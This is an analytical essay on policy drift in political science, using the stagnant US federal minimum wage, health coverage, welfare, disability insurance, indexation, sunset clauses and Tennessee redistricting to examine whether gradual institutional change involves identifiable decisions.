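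States that index their minimum wage, adjusting it for prices each year by law, suggest what updating the federal rate would have done. Ohio has indexed its rate since 2007. The rate was $7.30 in 2009, five cents above the federal rate, and $11.00 in 2026. In July 2009 dollars, $11.00 is worth about $7.02, compared with $4.63 for the federal rate. National inflation was the same for both rates, so nearly all of the gap comes from Ohio's adjustment clause.

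Other states have gone further than indexing. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sixteen states will raise their minimum wages on January 1* lists 2027 increases ranging from 26 cents in Nebraska to $1.27 in Michigan. Michigan's rate will rise about 9% to $15, far more than a year's inflation would require. Comparing the federal rate with the average state rate would therefore mix the effects of automatic updating with those of new decisions to raise low-wage workers' pay.

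### Turning metaphors into evidence

Drift, layering and conversion are metaphors, and Rocco and Thurston (2013) argued in *From metaphors to measures* that scholars lacked indicators clear enough to tell them apart. This made it hard to check a study's claim to have found one of them. They proposed observable indicators for several mechanisms and checked these against existing studies in political economy. One indicator is a rule's wording. Rocco and Thurston associate drift with plain language that people cannot easily bend. The minimum wage is a very plain rule, whereas the tax subsidy for workplace insurance left employers a great deal of choice.

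For drift, a researcher has to show not only that changed circumstances altered the effect of a fixed rule, but also that someone could have updated the rule and nobody did. The minimum wage and workplace health insurance compare as follows:

| What a researcher must show | Federal minimum wage | Workplace health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed rule** | The rate has been $7.25 since 2009 | Federal regulation changed little after 1974, but employers used their freedom differently |
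| **Changed circumstances** | Prices rose by 57% | Medical costs rose much faster than median wages |
| **Changed effect** | Purchasing power fell by 36% | The share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54% |
| **Available update** | Congress had raised the rate 22 times since 1938, and some states index theirs | Congress considered the Clinton plan and rival proposals |

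To check the first condition, a researcher needs both the statute and records of how officials applied it. The table shows that the minimum wage rate stayed the same, but it does not show whether officials enforced it equally well throughout.

Inflation's effect on the minimum wage is simple to measure, because the loss of purchasing power can be calculated from the price index. That calculation covers only the value of the legal minimum, however, and how much workers lost also depends on how many of them would otherwise have earned more. The effect of medical costs on health insurance is harder to isolate. Hacker names declining union membership and changing patterns of employment as further causes, and his figures do not separate their effects from those of medical costs.

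Without the fourth condition, any outdated law would count as drift, even if nobody had known how to update it. Hacker warns against assuming that a welfare state should naturally adjust to new risks, or that every gap between risks and benefits is deliberate. A defeated bill is good evidence that an update was available, as is a similar update by a neighbouring government. In the case of the minimum wage, members of Congress have also introduced a bill for a $25 minimum, which Kolhatkar (2026) cites in *Step One for the New Congress*.

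A missing bill is harder to interpret. If opponents are certain to win, supporters may not propose one, and the record will look the same as if nobody had cared. Hacker took this problem from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that power includes the ability to keep an issue off the agenda. A researcher can look for indirect signs, such as internal party papers or interviews with people who considered a proposal and gave up, but these are much easier to misread than a vote.

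Scholars also have no agreed way to say how large a change must be. Bandelow, Hornung and Klingner find in *A Multidimensional Operationalization of Policy Change* that theories of public policy divide change into "minor" and "major" or into several "orders", without common definitions or well-founded measures. A loss of 3% in a year, which an ordinary delay between increases could produce, would meet the same four conditions as the obviously large loss of 36%.

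### Drift from what?

To say that an institution has drifted, a researcher has to say what it has drifted from. The minimum wage has a stated purpose. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 aimed to eliminate working conditions harmful to the "minimum standard of living necessary for health, efficiency and general well-being of workers", in the words that the Marshall Independent's *16 years with minimum wage falling further behind cost of living* (2025) quotes. But this purpose contains no number. It also leaves open whether the minimum standard is a fixed set of goods or should rise as the country gets richer. Depending on the baseline, the history of the $7.25 rate looks quite different:

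| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| The rate in dollars | No change since 2009 |
| Prices since July 2009 | Down 36% |
| Prices since the peak of 1968 | Down 41% or 52%, depending on the index |
| The median hourly wage | Down from about 45% of the median in 2009 to about 30% in 2024 |

The two results for 1968 differ because they use different price series. The Marshall Independent values that year's rate at $15.09 in 2025 dollars, which would make $7.25 about 52% lower. Zipperer gets 41% by using revised series that show less past inflation than the ordinary index. Starting in 1968 also makes the decline look as large as possible, because the rate's real value peaked that year.

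Measured drift depends as much on the dates chosen as on the index. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the real minimum wage fell by 30% during the 1980s and by 20% between the mid-1990s and 2007, and Congress raised the minimum wage after each decline. A study of the 1980s alone would have found severe drift, while a comparison of the years just after each increase would have found much less. The present decline is unusual mainly because it has lasted so long.

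The federal minimum wage has drifted by a similar amount since 2009 whether it is measured against prices or median wages. The median hourly wage rose from about $16 in 2009 to about $24 in 2024. A minimum wage that had kept pace with prices would have been about $10.60 in 2024, or 44% of the median, almost the same share as in 2009. Indexing the minimum wage to prices would therefore have prevented nearly all of the drift by either measure.

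Comparing a minimum wage with prices gives a different result from comparing it with the median wage when ordinary pay grows much faster than prices. Suppose a minimum wage indexed to prices starts at half the median, and that over ten years prices rise by 10% and the median wage by 30%. The minimum wage will still buy what it did at the start, but it will have fallen to 42% of the median. It will have drifted relative to wages, even though every adjustment took place on time.

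The Economic Policy Institute proposes a minimum wage of two-thirds of the median wage, updated annually. By that standard, $7.25 was far too low when it took effect. This criticism of the original rate would apply even if the rate had kept its value since. Evidence that a rule is inadequate is easy to mistake for evidence that it has drifted, particularly when the same people make both complaints.

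A researcher also has to decide which institution to measure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tracks the highest federal, state or local minimum wage that applied in each of 131 places between 2000 and 2026, which treats all these minimums together as the institution. A cleaner in Michigan loses nothing directly when the federal rate loses value, because the state's higher rate applies. The federal statute has drifted whichever institution is measured, but it still sets the general minimum only in the remaining 20 states.

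Hacker's study also has a baseline problem. He compared American social policy since the 1970s with the protection it offered in the decades after the Second World War. Farrell (2005) recommended a later version of Hacker's argument in a blog post, *Layering and Drift*, and readers asked what the supposed increase in risk was being compared to. One pointed out that the elderly had once been the country's poorest group and no longer were. Another, writing about New Zealand, thought secure jobs for life had existed there for only about one working lifetime.

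Hacker's own article supports the first reader, since he reports that poverty among the elderly fell sharply in the 1970s and stayed fairly low. His claim is better supported for workers than for pensioners, and with 1975 as the baseline rather than 1935. He justified his baseline by arguing that welfare states embody aims as well as programmes and can fairly be judged by those aims. The Clinton White House had already made the same comparison in 1993, when it argued that coverage had grown steadily from the 1940s to the 1970s and then declined.

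### Reassessing the American cases

Most of Hacker's coverage figures ended in the late 1990s, and American policy has changed since he published them. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016) therefore re-examined retirement security and health coverage in *Reassessing Policy Drift*. They consider drift a useful concept, especially when legislatures are deadlocked, but argue that applying it requires a great deal of evidence because inaction is hard to see. They want researchers to compare policy outcomes, study how governments implement reforms meant to reduce drift, and pay attention to the period a study covers.

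In Hacker's one comparison between countries, the effect of taxes and transfers in reducing inequality grew by an average of 10% in 12 other rich countries during the 1980s and 1990s. In the United States it shrank slightly between 1986 and 1997. This suggests that economic change did not force the American result on every rich country. The evidence is indirect, though, because it measures redistribution, which Hacker insists elsewhere in the article is different from protection against risk.

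The period studied matters most for health insurance. In 2004 Hacker wrote that the trend towards wider public coverage "appears to have run its course". Six years later, Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, which extended Medicaid and subsidised private insurance for people who did not get it through work. Researchers who ended their study in 2004 would find drift with no sign of ending, but if they continued into the 2010s they would find a long delay followed by a large update.

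That update's reach also depended on how the government carried it out. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could refuse the Medicaid expansion, and many did. A poor adult without children could therefore gain coverage in one state and remain uninsured in the next, under the same federal law. National figures would show that the reform had reduced drift, but not that its effect depended heavily on where people lived.

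These changes limit how far Hacker's conclusion applies, but they don't overturn his account of the years he studied. Drift in health coverage was neither permanent nor uniform. His later work with Galvin used the histories of four policies to examine what happens after drift.

It can be unclear whether a new law counts as an update, as with drug coverage for the elderly. *Policy drift and its reversal* treats this coverage as a case in which people who had favoured drift decided to end it. But Hacker wrote that the drug benefit Congress enacted in 2003 would cover only a very small share of the elderly's expected spending on medicines. He thought most of the gap in protection from drug costs remained, although the law was clearly better than no benefit.

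## Does gradual change happen without decisions?

Describing drift, layering, conversion and slow displacement as institutional change without explicit decisions is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody made a relevant choice at any stage, or that people made many choices without choosing the eventual result. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether somebody could have stopped the change, and when.

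A decision event is a choice by an identifiable person or body at an identifiable time. A vote in parliament is a decision event, and so is a court ruling, but a gradual rise in prices is not. For each type of change one can ask who chose, when they did so, whether a record exists, and whether they aimed at the final result. The standard cases suggest these answers:

| Type | Who chose? | When? | On record? | Did they aim at the final result? |
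|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displacement by law** | A legislature or new rulers | When they replaced the rule | Yes | Usually |
| **Displacement by defection** | Many people or firms, separately | Over years | Only in scattered records | Rarely |
| **Layering** | A legislature or other rule-maker | At each addition | Yes | Some supporters may have, but no enactment adopted it |
| **Conversion** | Judges, officials or an organisation's leaders | At each ruling or instruction | Usually | Sometimes, though each ruling settled something narrower |
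| **Drift** | Opponents of an update, or nobody | Whenever they stopped one, or never | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Decisions about something smaller

The idea that gradual change happens without decisions fits layering worst, because layering consists of new rules that somebody has to enact. Parliament passed an Act for each reform of the House of Lords, though it never voted on their combined result.

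People who vote for the same layer may have different plans for it. Some supporters of private pensions in Europe hoped to weaken the public schemes, while others may have just wanted another way to save. The two groups would look the same in the votes on a pension bill, and Mahoney and Thelen warn against inferring a long-run strategy from short-run conduct.

Conversion leaves a rule's text alone, but someone with authority usually has to adopt the new reading, as federal judges did when they applied the Sherman Act to unions. In a chapter of Mahoney and Thelen's volume, Adam Sheingate describes three episodes in which members of the US Congress found new ways to apply its procedural rules. Each greatly affected the relative power of the Speaker of the House and of minorities in the legislature. Sheingate thinks these rules are ambiguous enough to fight over, whereas many scholars had treated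 them as clear agreements that help members coordinate. In his view, a member who wins such a fight sets a precedent.

Precedent also helps explain how one decision can grow into a long process. Capoccia argues that courts tend to leave a rule's meaning alone partly because following earlier rulings saves judges work and lets them present themselves as bound by existing law. But the same habit would protect a new reading once a court had adopted it, so hundreds of routine judgments could follow from a single contested one. A historian could date the contested ruling even if most of its effects came much later.

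Conversion inside an organisation can be harder to date. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission and slowly became a community organisation as society grew more secular. According to Mahoney and Thelen, new leaders steered this change from within. The leaders' choices about staff and programmes probably left records, but they could have made those choices without ever meeting to agree to give up the religious mission.

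Displacement by defection involves the most choices. Every worker in China who leaves a state enterprise for a private firm makes a choice, and a personnel file would show the date. But the workers are choosing jobs, and none of them has to want the state system to disappear. It would be odd to say this change happened without decisions, though no single decision caused it.

Layering, conversion and most slow displacement happen through decisions that a researcher can often date, so it is wrong to describe them as happening "without explicit decisions". However, the people making those decisions don't decide on the cumulative outcome.

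### Is drift deliberate?

Whether drift happens without decisions is harder to settle, partly because Hacker, its main theorist, has described it in different ways. In 2004, he left the question to research. He thought the gap between American social programmes and the risks people faced had grown partly inadvertently, because the programmes were hard to change, and partly through deliberate strategies by opponents of the welfare state.

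Baines (2019), in *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies*, recounts how the definition then narrowed. By 2010, Hacker and Pierson were distinguishing drift from simple inaction. Inaction counted as drift only if policymakers knew of alternatives and failed to adopt them because intense minorities pressured them or someone exploited a veto. In 2015, Hacker and colleagues wrote that drift occurs when institutions or policies are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts.

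Five years later, Galvin and Hacker wrote, "Drift does not require active blocking." Supporters of updating a law may lack a coalition large enough to get the change through American political institutions. Legislators may also put off maintaining the law because they give priority to others. Galvin and Hacker still regard intentional blocking as the most interesting case for theory.

Mahoney and Thelen leave room for both views. They define drift by a shift in the environment, without mentioning anyone's purpose, but then describe people who choose not to respond to that shift. They also say that institutional change in general can grow out of struggles whose result "no party explicitly sought".

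Suppose prices rise for ten years while a benefit stays at the same amount, and nobody in the legislature thinks about it. This is drift by Galvin and Hacker's account but not by the 2015 definition, which requires someone to be holding the benefit in place. The recipients lose the same amount either way. The 2015 definition therefore doesn't show that there is a decision behind every such loss, because it counts a loss as drift only if a decision was involved.

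Béland and Powell, writing about continuity and change in social policy, repeat a warning that terms such as drift and layering often describe a change without explaining it. A researcher who has shown that a rule drifted still has to find out who, if anyone, prevented it from being updated.

### Four ways for an update not to happen

*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and ’t Hart, 2019) sorts government inaction by its causes. Inaction can be calculated, as when a government waits for better evidence, or ideological, as when ministers believe the state should stay out. It can also be imposed by powerful opponents or a stalemate, reluctant because policymakers lack money or effective tools, or inadvertent because they never see the problem.

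This classification does not quite separate inaction with a decision from inaction without one. Imposed inaction, for instance, covers both a government that a lobby has defeated and a government stuck in a genuine stalemate. For drift, it is more useful to distinguish four situations:

| Situation | Did anyone decide against updating? | Was anyone aware? | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded vote against an update** | Yes, in public | Yes | Official records |
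| **Quiet obstruction** | Yes, in private | Yes | Internal papers and interviews |
| **Update nobody could pass** | No | Yes | Rival proposals and failed talks |
| **Change nobody noticed** | No | No | A lack of warnings or proposals |

A recorded vote is the easiest to interpret, but a member who votes against a bill has not necessarily chosen to let the rule decay. She may reject a 20% increase in a benefit because she wants 10%.

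People can deliberately keep a rule outdated by blocking updates to it out of public view. For example, a committee chair may never schedule a bill that would update the rule, or a lobby may persuade ministers not to propose one. Galvin and Hacker think that blocking attracts people with unpopular aims because the public can seldom trace it to them. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of power over the agenda.

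Researchers generally have to ask the people involved to find obstruction. *Policy drift in social care reform across the four UK nations*, from SCIE, a British social care organisation, describes a study that drew on 31 policy documents and 65 interviews with officials, care providers and others, conducted between 2019 and 2021. The researchers wanted to know why reform had progressed unevenly. Scotland, for example, had introduced free personal care for people aged 65 and over in 2002.

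Knowing who gained from an outdated rule is no substitute for such evidence because, as Baines points out, drift can benefit people who did nothing to cause it. They may learn to take advantage of the new conditions, and over time what they want may also change. They then have a reason to resist updating the rule, but that reason may have appeared long after the drift began.

An update can also fail even when everyone wants one. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes out of 100, and every member wants to raise a benefit that inflation has eroded. Fifty-five members would fund the increase only with a new tax, and the other 45 only by cutting other spending. Neither plan can get 60 votes, so the benefit keeps losing value while the two sides negotiate.

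Mansbridge (2012) writes in *On the Importance of Getting Things Done* that "trend plus inaction equals drift." She applies this to trends that have outside causes and that nobody can stop. In the United States, she argues, business interests dominate democracy as a result, so a stalemate can favour one side even if nobody chose it. The Roosevelt Institute's *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* makes a similar argument about incomes. It also reports that the United States has more veto players than nearly any other advanced democracy, which makes stalemate more likely there.

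The deferred maintenance that Galvin and Hacker mention is a borderline case. Legislators who spend a session on a tax bill have made a decision about taxes. It seems fair to say they also made a decision about the benefit they neglected only if they knew what the delay would do and accepted it.

When nobody notices that a rule has gone out of date, nobody makes a decision about it. McConnell and ’t Hart describe how this happens in organisations. Subordinates tone down bad news before it reaches the top, leaders of centralised organisations have too much to attend to, and specialised departments keep information to themselves. They cite Amy Zegart's study of the CIA, which found that before the 11 September 2001 attacks the agency's staff could not recognise and act on the threat from Al Qaeda because they still had a Cold War outlook.

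Even in such cases, complete ignorance is probably rare, since someone junior may well have noticed but lacked the rank to act. It is more plausible that the people who could have changed the rule did not know.

One rule can pass through several of these situations. *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, retells an example from Hacker and Pierson. An obscure, decades-old provision of American tax law turned out to let hedge fund managers have their fees taxed as capital gains, at a much lower rate than ordinary income. Nobody had anticipated this use. Attempts to close the loophole later failed in the Senate. By then, at least some senators knew the rule's full effect and were choosing to keep it, so whether the case involved a decision depends on the period in question.

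Nobody seems to know how common each situation is, and the published cases are a poor guide. Researchers can only study drift that someone has noticed, and open fights leave better records than neglect. Galvin and Hacker, for example, wanted to trace the consequences of drift, so they sensibly chose long-running cases that other scholars had already studied well. But a collection of such cases will probably contain too many blocked bills and too few rules that became outdated without anyone noticing.

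### Incumbents who can wait

Capoccia gives reasons to suspect a decision even where a rule has stayed the same. He thinks theorists of gradual change focus too much on reformers. Society changes all the time, if only because people retire or die and others take their places, and institutions do not automatically follow. In his view, opponents of institutional change create this gap between society and its institutions.

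One of their methods is to control the timing of reform. If a scandal forces them to put reform on the agenda, they can promise action, wait for public interest to fade, and then make a cosmetic change or drop the matter.

Capoccia takes his main examples from research on company law. After financial scandals in the 2000s, French politicians repeatedly called for tighter rules on executive pay, and the government kept handing the issue to industry committees. Laws passed in 2005 and 2007 imposed only mild disclosure requirements. A 2009 law limited benefits for senior executives, but only at companies that had received public money.

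In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, the press took an unusual interest in the rights of minority shareholders, and the government called for reform. The government negotiated with managers' associations for two years and reached a compromise much closer to the managers' position than to its own. By then the press had lost interest, and the managers' lobbying kept even the compromise from becoming law.

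These cases show that delay can consist of recorded decisions, such as a minister referring a question to a committee. But explaining why rules stayed the same, as Capoccia does, doesn't show that their effects changed. He notes that control over timing has something in common with drift, and suggests that it helps incumbents when strategic inaction may not be enough. His mechanism also starts with a public demand for reform, so it doesn't apply when a rule goes out of date and nobody asks for an update.

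Capoccia's argument about entrenched ideas applies more to conversion. West Germany's 1949 constitution and related laws allowed the state to act against political activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The Constitutional Court defined this order in 1952, and in 1975 it upheld the political vetting of civil servants despite heated controversy. Laws on parties, associations, speech and public employment all relied on the same distinction between legitimate and illegitimate politics. Capoccia argues that this consistency gives judges and officials a strong incentive not to reinterpret any one of the rules. If he is right, datable rulings can matter as much in keeping a rule's meaning stable as in changing it.

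### The choice at the start

Drift may also trace back to a decision made when a rule was designed. A legislature that sets a benefit as a fixed cash amount could have tied it to prices instead, so decades of decline in its real value might follow from one forgotten choice. Apparent drift would then be the late result of a critical juncture. Galvin and Hacker give this idea some support when they say that policymakers try hard to include automatic updates because later revision is so difficult. Lawmakers who know this and still leave out automatic updates may be choosing the decline.

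Archival research would have to establish whether the drafters chose to leave the benefit unindexed. They may have debated indexing and rejected it, which would be a decision event. Or the idea may never have occurred to them, in which case the missing clause was only an oversight. Mahoney and Thelen stress that people who write rules cannot anticipate all the situations in which others will have to apply them.

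The division of work between doctors and pharmacists in Britain is a good test because its origin is well documented. According to Baines, family doctors could dispense the medicines they recommended until 1913, when a new national insurance scheme required them to write prescriptions for insured patients to take to a pharmacy, except in some rural areas. The Liberal government believed that doctors who sold medicines would prescribe too many. The National Health Service took over the arrangement in 1948.

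Computers have since made it much easier to monitor what doctors prescribe, and machines can do much of the dispensing. By the mid-1980s, leading pharmacists wanted their profession to spend more time on services to patients. A government plan in 2000 extended the pharmacists' role but kept the division. Baines attributes the division's survival since then to the commercial interests of pharmacy owners, who stood to lose millions of pounds in NHS revenue.

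The rule therefore began with a decision, which ministers made in 1913 with the stated aim of stopping doctors from profiteering. They were not deciding how pharmacists should spend their time in an age of computers. Their decision explains why the rule exists, but the later history, including the owners' interest in keeping the rule, is needed to explain why it outlived its original purpose.

Baines applies the concept of drift inconsistently to this case. He argues that drift can occur without any blocked attempt at reform, and that researchers should separate drift from people's responses to it. Yet he classes the decades before 2000 as simple inaction and calls only the later period drift, citing the veto by commercial interests. If his general argument is right, the drift began when circumstances changed, even if no one had vetoed anything yet.

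Calling every original design a critical juncture also stretches the term. The launch of national insurance might qualify, but an ordinary statute passed in settled times would not. Every formal rule began with a decision, since somebody had to make it, so the claim that drift began with a decision is informative only if that decision left later lawmakers little chance to correct it. Congress never tied the federal minimum wage to prices, for example, but it has often raised the rate.

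A rule's designers decide who will have to win a vote later. If a benefit rises automatically with prices, the people who want it to shrink have to pass a law.

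## Do the people harmed by drift get the rules updated?

People who lose from drift have a reason to organise against it, so in principle their efforts could correct it. Galvin and Hacker looked for such a correction in four American policies from the mid-twentieth century to about 2020. Earlier studies had mostly dealt with the winners, who try to keep a rule as it is. Galvin and Hacker studied what the losers do and how their efforts change later politics.

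They start from four features of drift and expect each to produce a certain response:

| Feature of drift | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The rule stays in force | Losers work around it, often through state governments, courts or agencies |
| Its effects change | Organisations that relied on the old effects look for new money, members and allies |
| New problems appear | New organisations form to represent the people affected |
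| The process is slow and hard to see | Responses come late, when opponents of an update may already be powerful |

They divide the losers into old and new groups. Old groups originally backed the rule or grew up around it, like a trade union whose membership depends on a labour law from the 1930s. New groups form because of the problems drift creates, often to help people the old groups never served. The two may want similar things, but they compete for money and disagree about strategy.

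Galvin and Hacker mainly argue that drift both mobilises people and narrows what they can do. The worse a rule works, the more people demand a change, but their workarounds have to fit around the old rule and cause new problems.

### Four American policies

The four policies differ in whether drift made them shrink or expand, and in whether Congress eventually passed a major revision:

| Policy | Direction of drift | Time without major revision | Main workaround | Outcome by 2020 |
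|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labour law** | Shrank | 61 years (1959–2020) | State employment laws | No major revision |
| **Health care** | Shrank | 45 years (1965–2010) | State health reforms | Affordable Care Act, 2010 |
| **Welfare** | Expanded | 61 years (1935–1996) | State experiments under federal waivers | New law, 1996 |
| **Disability insurance** | Expanded | 64 years (1956–2020) | A separate law against discrimination | No major revision |

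These periods overstate how long each policy drifted, because each begins with a law rather than with the first change in its effects. Drift in health coverage, for example, began only around the mid-1970s, so it lasted closer to 35 years than 45, which is still most of a working life.

The labour law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs relations between unions and private employers. Congress last revised it in 1959. Unions tried again in 1978 and 2009, and in 1992 and 1994 they had majorities for reform in both houses, but opponents stopped the bills with Senate filibusters. Meanwhile, the unionised share of private-sector workers fell from about a third in the 1940s to 6.4% in 2018.

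States could not write better labour laws, because the Supreme Court had barred them from regulating activities even "arguably" governed by the federal act. Campaigners instead turned to state employment laws, which set minimum standards and let individual workers sue. Unions also paid for campaigns among non-members, such as the Fight for $15, while new groups organised day labourers, domestic workers and others whom the act excludes. But a right to sue does not help workers to bargain together. Some economists also think workers have less reason to join a union if the law already gives them what the union would have won.

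In health care, the old groups included industrial unions that wanted to preserve workplace insurance because they could negotiate it for their members. New groups demanded public insurance for everyone. With Congress deadlocked, Massachusetts passed a law requiring individuals to obtain coverage. Galvin and Hacker think federal law probably prevented the state from putting this duty on employers, so the old rules shaped even the workaround.

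The Affordable Care Act became possible partly because drift had begun to hurt the groups that had benefited from it. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost ten percentage points. Insurers were losing customers, and hospitals were treating more people who could not pay. The industry also feared that Congress might expand public insurance without consulting it. Much of the industry therefore accepted a reform that left workplace insurance in place.

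Welfare drifted the other way. Congress created Aid to Dependent Children in 1935 as a small programme for poor single mothers who did not work. The number of families receiving it more than tripled between 1962 and 1982, and by 1995 it had quintupled. This drift harmed conservatives who objected to the programme's growth. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995 and could block large cuts, so reformers went to the states. By President Clinton's first term, 43 states had permission to depart from the federal rules. Wisconsin replaced the programme with one that set time limits and helped people find jobs, and Congress drew on such experiments in 1996.

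Disability insurance began in 1956 with strict medical tests. Recipients grew from 0.18% of the workforce in 1957 to 4.7% in 2016, according to Galvin and Hacker. The business groups that had opposed the programme mostly gave up, while organisations supporting it multiplied. Congress left the programme alone and in 1990 passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans discrimination at work and elsewhere. The two laws are poorly coordinated, and some employers have argued that they need not accommodate a former employee who receives disability insurance, since anyone who qualifies for it must be unable to work.

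This last case only partly meets Galvin and Hacker's own definition of drift, which requires a rule and its interpretation to stay the same. A 1984 law made it harder to end someone's benefits and ordered new standards for assessing claims. Officials then gave more weight to whether an applicant could realistically work, even where no medical test could verify the problem. By the mid-2000s, more than half of recipients had mental or musculoskeletal conditions. An ageing population and more women in the workforce also increased the number of recipients, but a good part of the expansion was deliberate.

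A major revision also does not necessarily update a rule, in the sense of restoring its original effect. The Affordable Care Act comes fairly close, since it widened coverage that had been shrinking. The 1996 welfare law, by contrast, imposed work requirements on a programme that Congress had designed for mothers without jobs. The revision left many of the people who depended on the programme worse off, and their main organisation, the National Welfare Rights Organization, had gone bankrupt in 1975.

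### Two revisions in four cases

Galvin and Hacker wanted to compare policies that Congress had revised with policies it had not, so they chose two of each. The even split therefore doesn't show how often Congress corrects drift.

Restricting the study to long-running, well-studied cases also leaves out rules that lawmakers fixed quickly. As a contrast, Galvin and Hacker briefly describe American mortgage lending, where lenders treated women as worse credit risks than men even as more women took jobs and evidence grew that they were better risks. Women's groups lobbied and sued, and Congress banned the practice in 1974. Galvin and Hacker think many policies, including taxes, tariffs and defence spending, probably drift in this milder way between fairly frequent revisions. A sample of long cases therefore makes correction look slower than it is. The sample also omits drift that nobody noticed,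 which makes correction look more common than it is.

Researchers who wanted to estimate how often drifting rules get updated would have to list many rules that were exposed to changing circumstances in, say, 1970, without knowing what became of them, and then track them all. They would also have to allow for unfinished cases, since Congress may still revise a law it had left alone by 2020. Nobody appears to have done this. The four histories show that drift can last for decades despite organised opposition and that a large revision is possible even then, but they don't show how likely either outcome is.

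### Why blocking is easier

Supporters of an update have to win at every stage of making a law, while opponents need to win only once. Suppose a bill has to pass five stages, including committees, both houses and the president, and has an 80% chance at each. If the chances are independent, the probability that it becomes law is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The opponents expect to lose four fights out of five, yet they stop the bill two times in three. In practice the chances are correlated, because a bill that is popular in one house is likely to be popular in the other. A real bill with these odds would therefore do somewhat better, though its opponents would still have the advantage.

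Opponents of an update also need less unity than its supporters, who have to agree on a particular bill. Opponents can object to the bill for incompatible reasons, and they can do less between bills because the rule keeps drifting anyway.

Drift may nevertheless reduce this advantage by making the existing rule less attractive. Suppose an update needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the senator who would cast the sixtieth wants a certain benefit to be worth $80. A bill would restore it to $100. If inflation has reduced the benefit to $70, she votes no, because $70 is closer to what she wants than $100 is. Once the benefit falls below $60, the bill is closer and she votes yes, even though there has been no election and she still wants $80. Galvin and Hacker describe this possibility more generally, but add that large reforms usually need a change of lawmakers as well.

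Both of their revisions followed such a change. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, two years before the welfare law, and Democrats held both Congress and the presidency when they passed the Affordable Care Act. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift shaped what these laws contained and who supported them. That is plausible, but four cases cannot show how much drift and the elections each contributed to the passage of either law. In labour law, drift seems to have made an update less likely, because shrinking unions had less money and fewer voters to offer the politicians who might have helped them.

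Voters seldom lead the demand for updates. A woman who lost her health insurance in 2005 knew she was uninsured, but to blame Congress for failing to act, she would also have needed to know that there had been a bill, what it would have done by 2005, and whether it would have covered her. Experts disagree about such questions. If Congress had enacted a cut instead, she could at least have compared her insurance before and after. Voters can matter a great deal once an issue becomes prominent, but they usually depend on politicians and organised groups to tell them that something is missing and to propose a remedy.

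### Changing what happens when nobody acts

Legislators can reduce the advantage of blocking by deciding in advance what will happen if they later do nothing. *Elbridge Gerry's Salamander*, a book about American electoral districts, calls this the "reversionary outcome". For an ordinary law it is the old rule, which is why drift needs no vote. Several devices change the outcome:

| Device | If nobody acts | Dated decision it creates |
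|---|---|---|
| **None** | The old rule continues | None |
| **Indexation** | The amount follows prices | A law to stop or reduce the adjustment |
| **Sunset clause** | The rule expires | A vote to renew it, or its expiry |
| **Scheduled review** | The old rule continues past a deadline | The review, or the missed deadline |
| **Review with automatic effect** | The reviewed rule takes over | A law to stop or postpone it |

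Indexation worked well for American pensioners. Before 1975, they had to wait for Congress to pass a special act whenever prices rose (Social Security Administration, *Prior Cost-of-Living Adjustments*). In 1972, Senator Frank Church attached an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit. The amendment increased benefits by 20% immediately and provided for automatic annual increases from 1975 (Social Security Administration, *1972 COLA Amendments*).

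The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that almost 20% of Americans aged 65 and over were poor in 1972, nearly double the rate for everyone else. By 1983 the figure was 14.5%, slightly below the rate for the rest of the population. Indexation does not explain all of this decline, because Congress had also raised benefits generally in the late 1960s and 1970s.

An indexed rule can still drift in ways that the index does not measure. If the population ages, each pension keeps its value but the cost to each worker rises. The Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* blames the benefit formulas of the 1970s for this. Under the older system, Congress could reduce the programme's long-run deficits by not raising benefits as the economy grew, and the new formulas removed that option. The Congressional Research Service's *Automatic Cost of Living Adjustments* reports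 an argument that indexation discourages lawmakers from revisiting a programme. Automatic updating for inflation may therefore make other kinds of drift more likely.

Legislators who index a benefit also give up the chance to vote for popular increases. For this reason, Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, found it remarkable that programmes making up more than a third of the federal budget had indexing provisions.

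A sunset clause sets a date on which a law, or part of it, expires. The expiry should force a decision, but only if it has consequences. Many American laws authorise funding for a programme until a certain year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for activities linked to 512 of them. The rules of both houses may restrict such spending, but members have often waived them. The laws that created the programmes can also remain in force without a current authorisation. In the Congressional Budget Office's report for fiscal year 2024, 49% of the expired authorisations had lapsed at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. Defence is the exception, because Congress has historically renewed the defence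 authorisation every year.

A sunset clause can lead to a vote on time, but legislators may vote to keep an old rule. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 placed certain states and counties under special federal supervision for a limited period, and Congress repeatedly extended the supervision, most recently in 2006. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places were supervised. The majority wrote that Congress had gathered a large amount of new evidence but had then re-enacted a formula based on 40-year-old facts.

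### Redrawing electoral districts

Tennessee's electoral districts show why a deadline needs enforcement. The state constitution required the legislature to redistribute its seats among the counties every ten years, and it did so from 1871 to 1901. For more than 60 years after that, every proposal to redistribute them failed, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Baker v. Carr* (1962). Meanwhile, the number of eligible voters grew from 487,380 to 2,092,891, partly because women had gained the vote, and the distribution of voters among the counties changed greatly.

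The legislature could ignore its duty because the old map stayed in force whenever a proposal failed. *Reynolds Reconsidered* (2011) says that members of such legislatures had no incentive to vote themselves out of power. The people harmed could hardly vote the legislators out, because the outdated map had reduced the weight of their votes.

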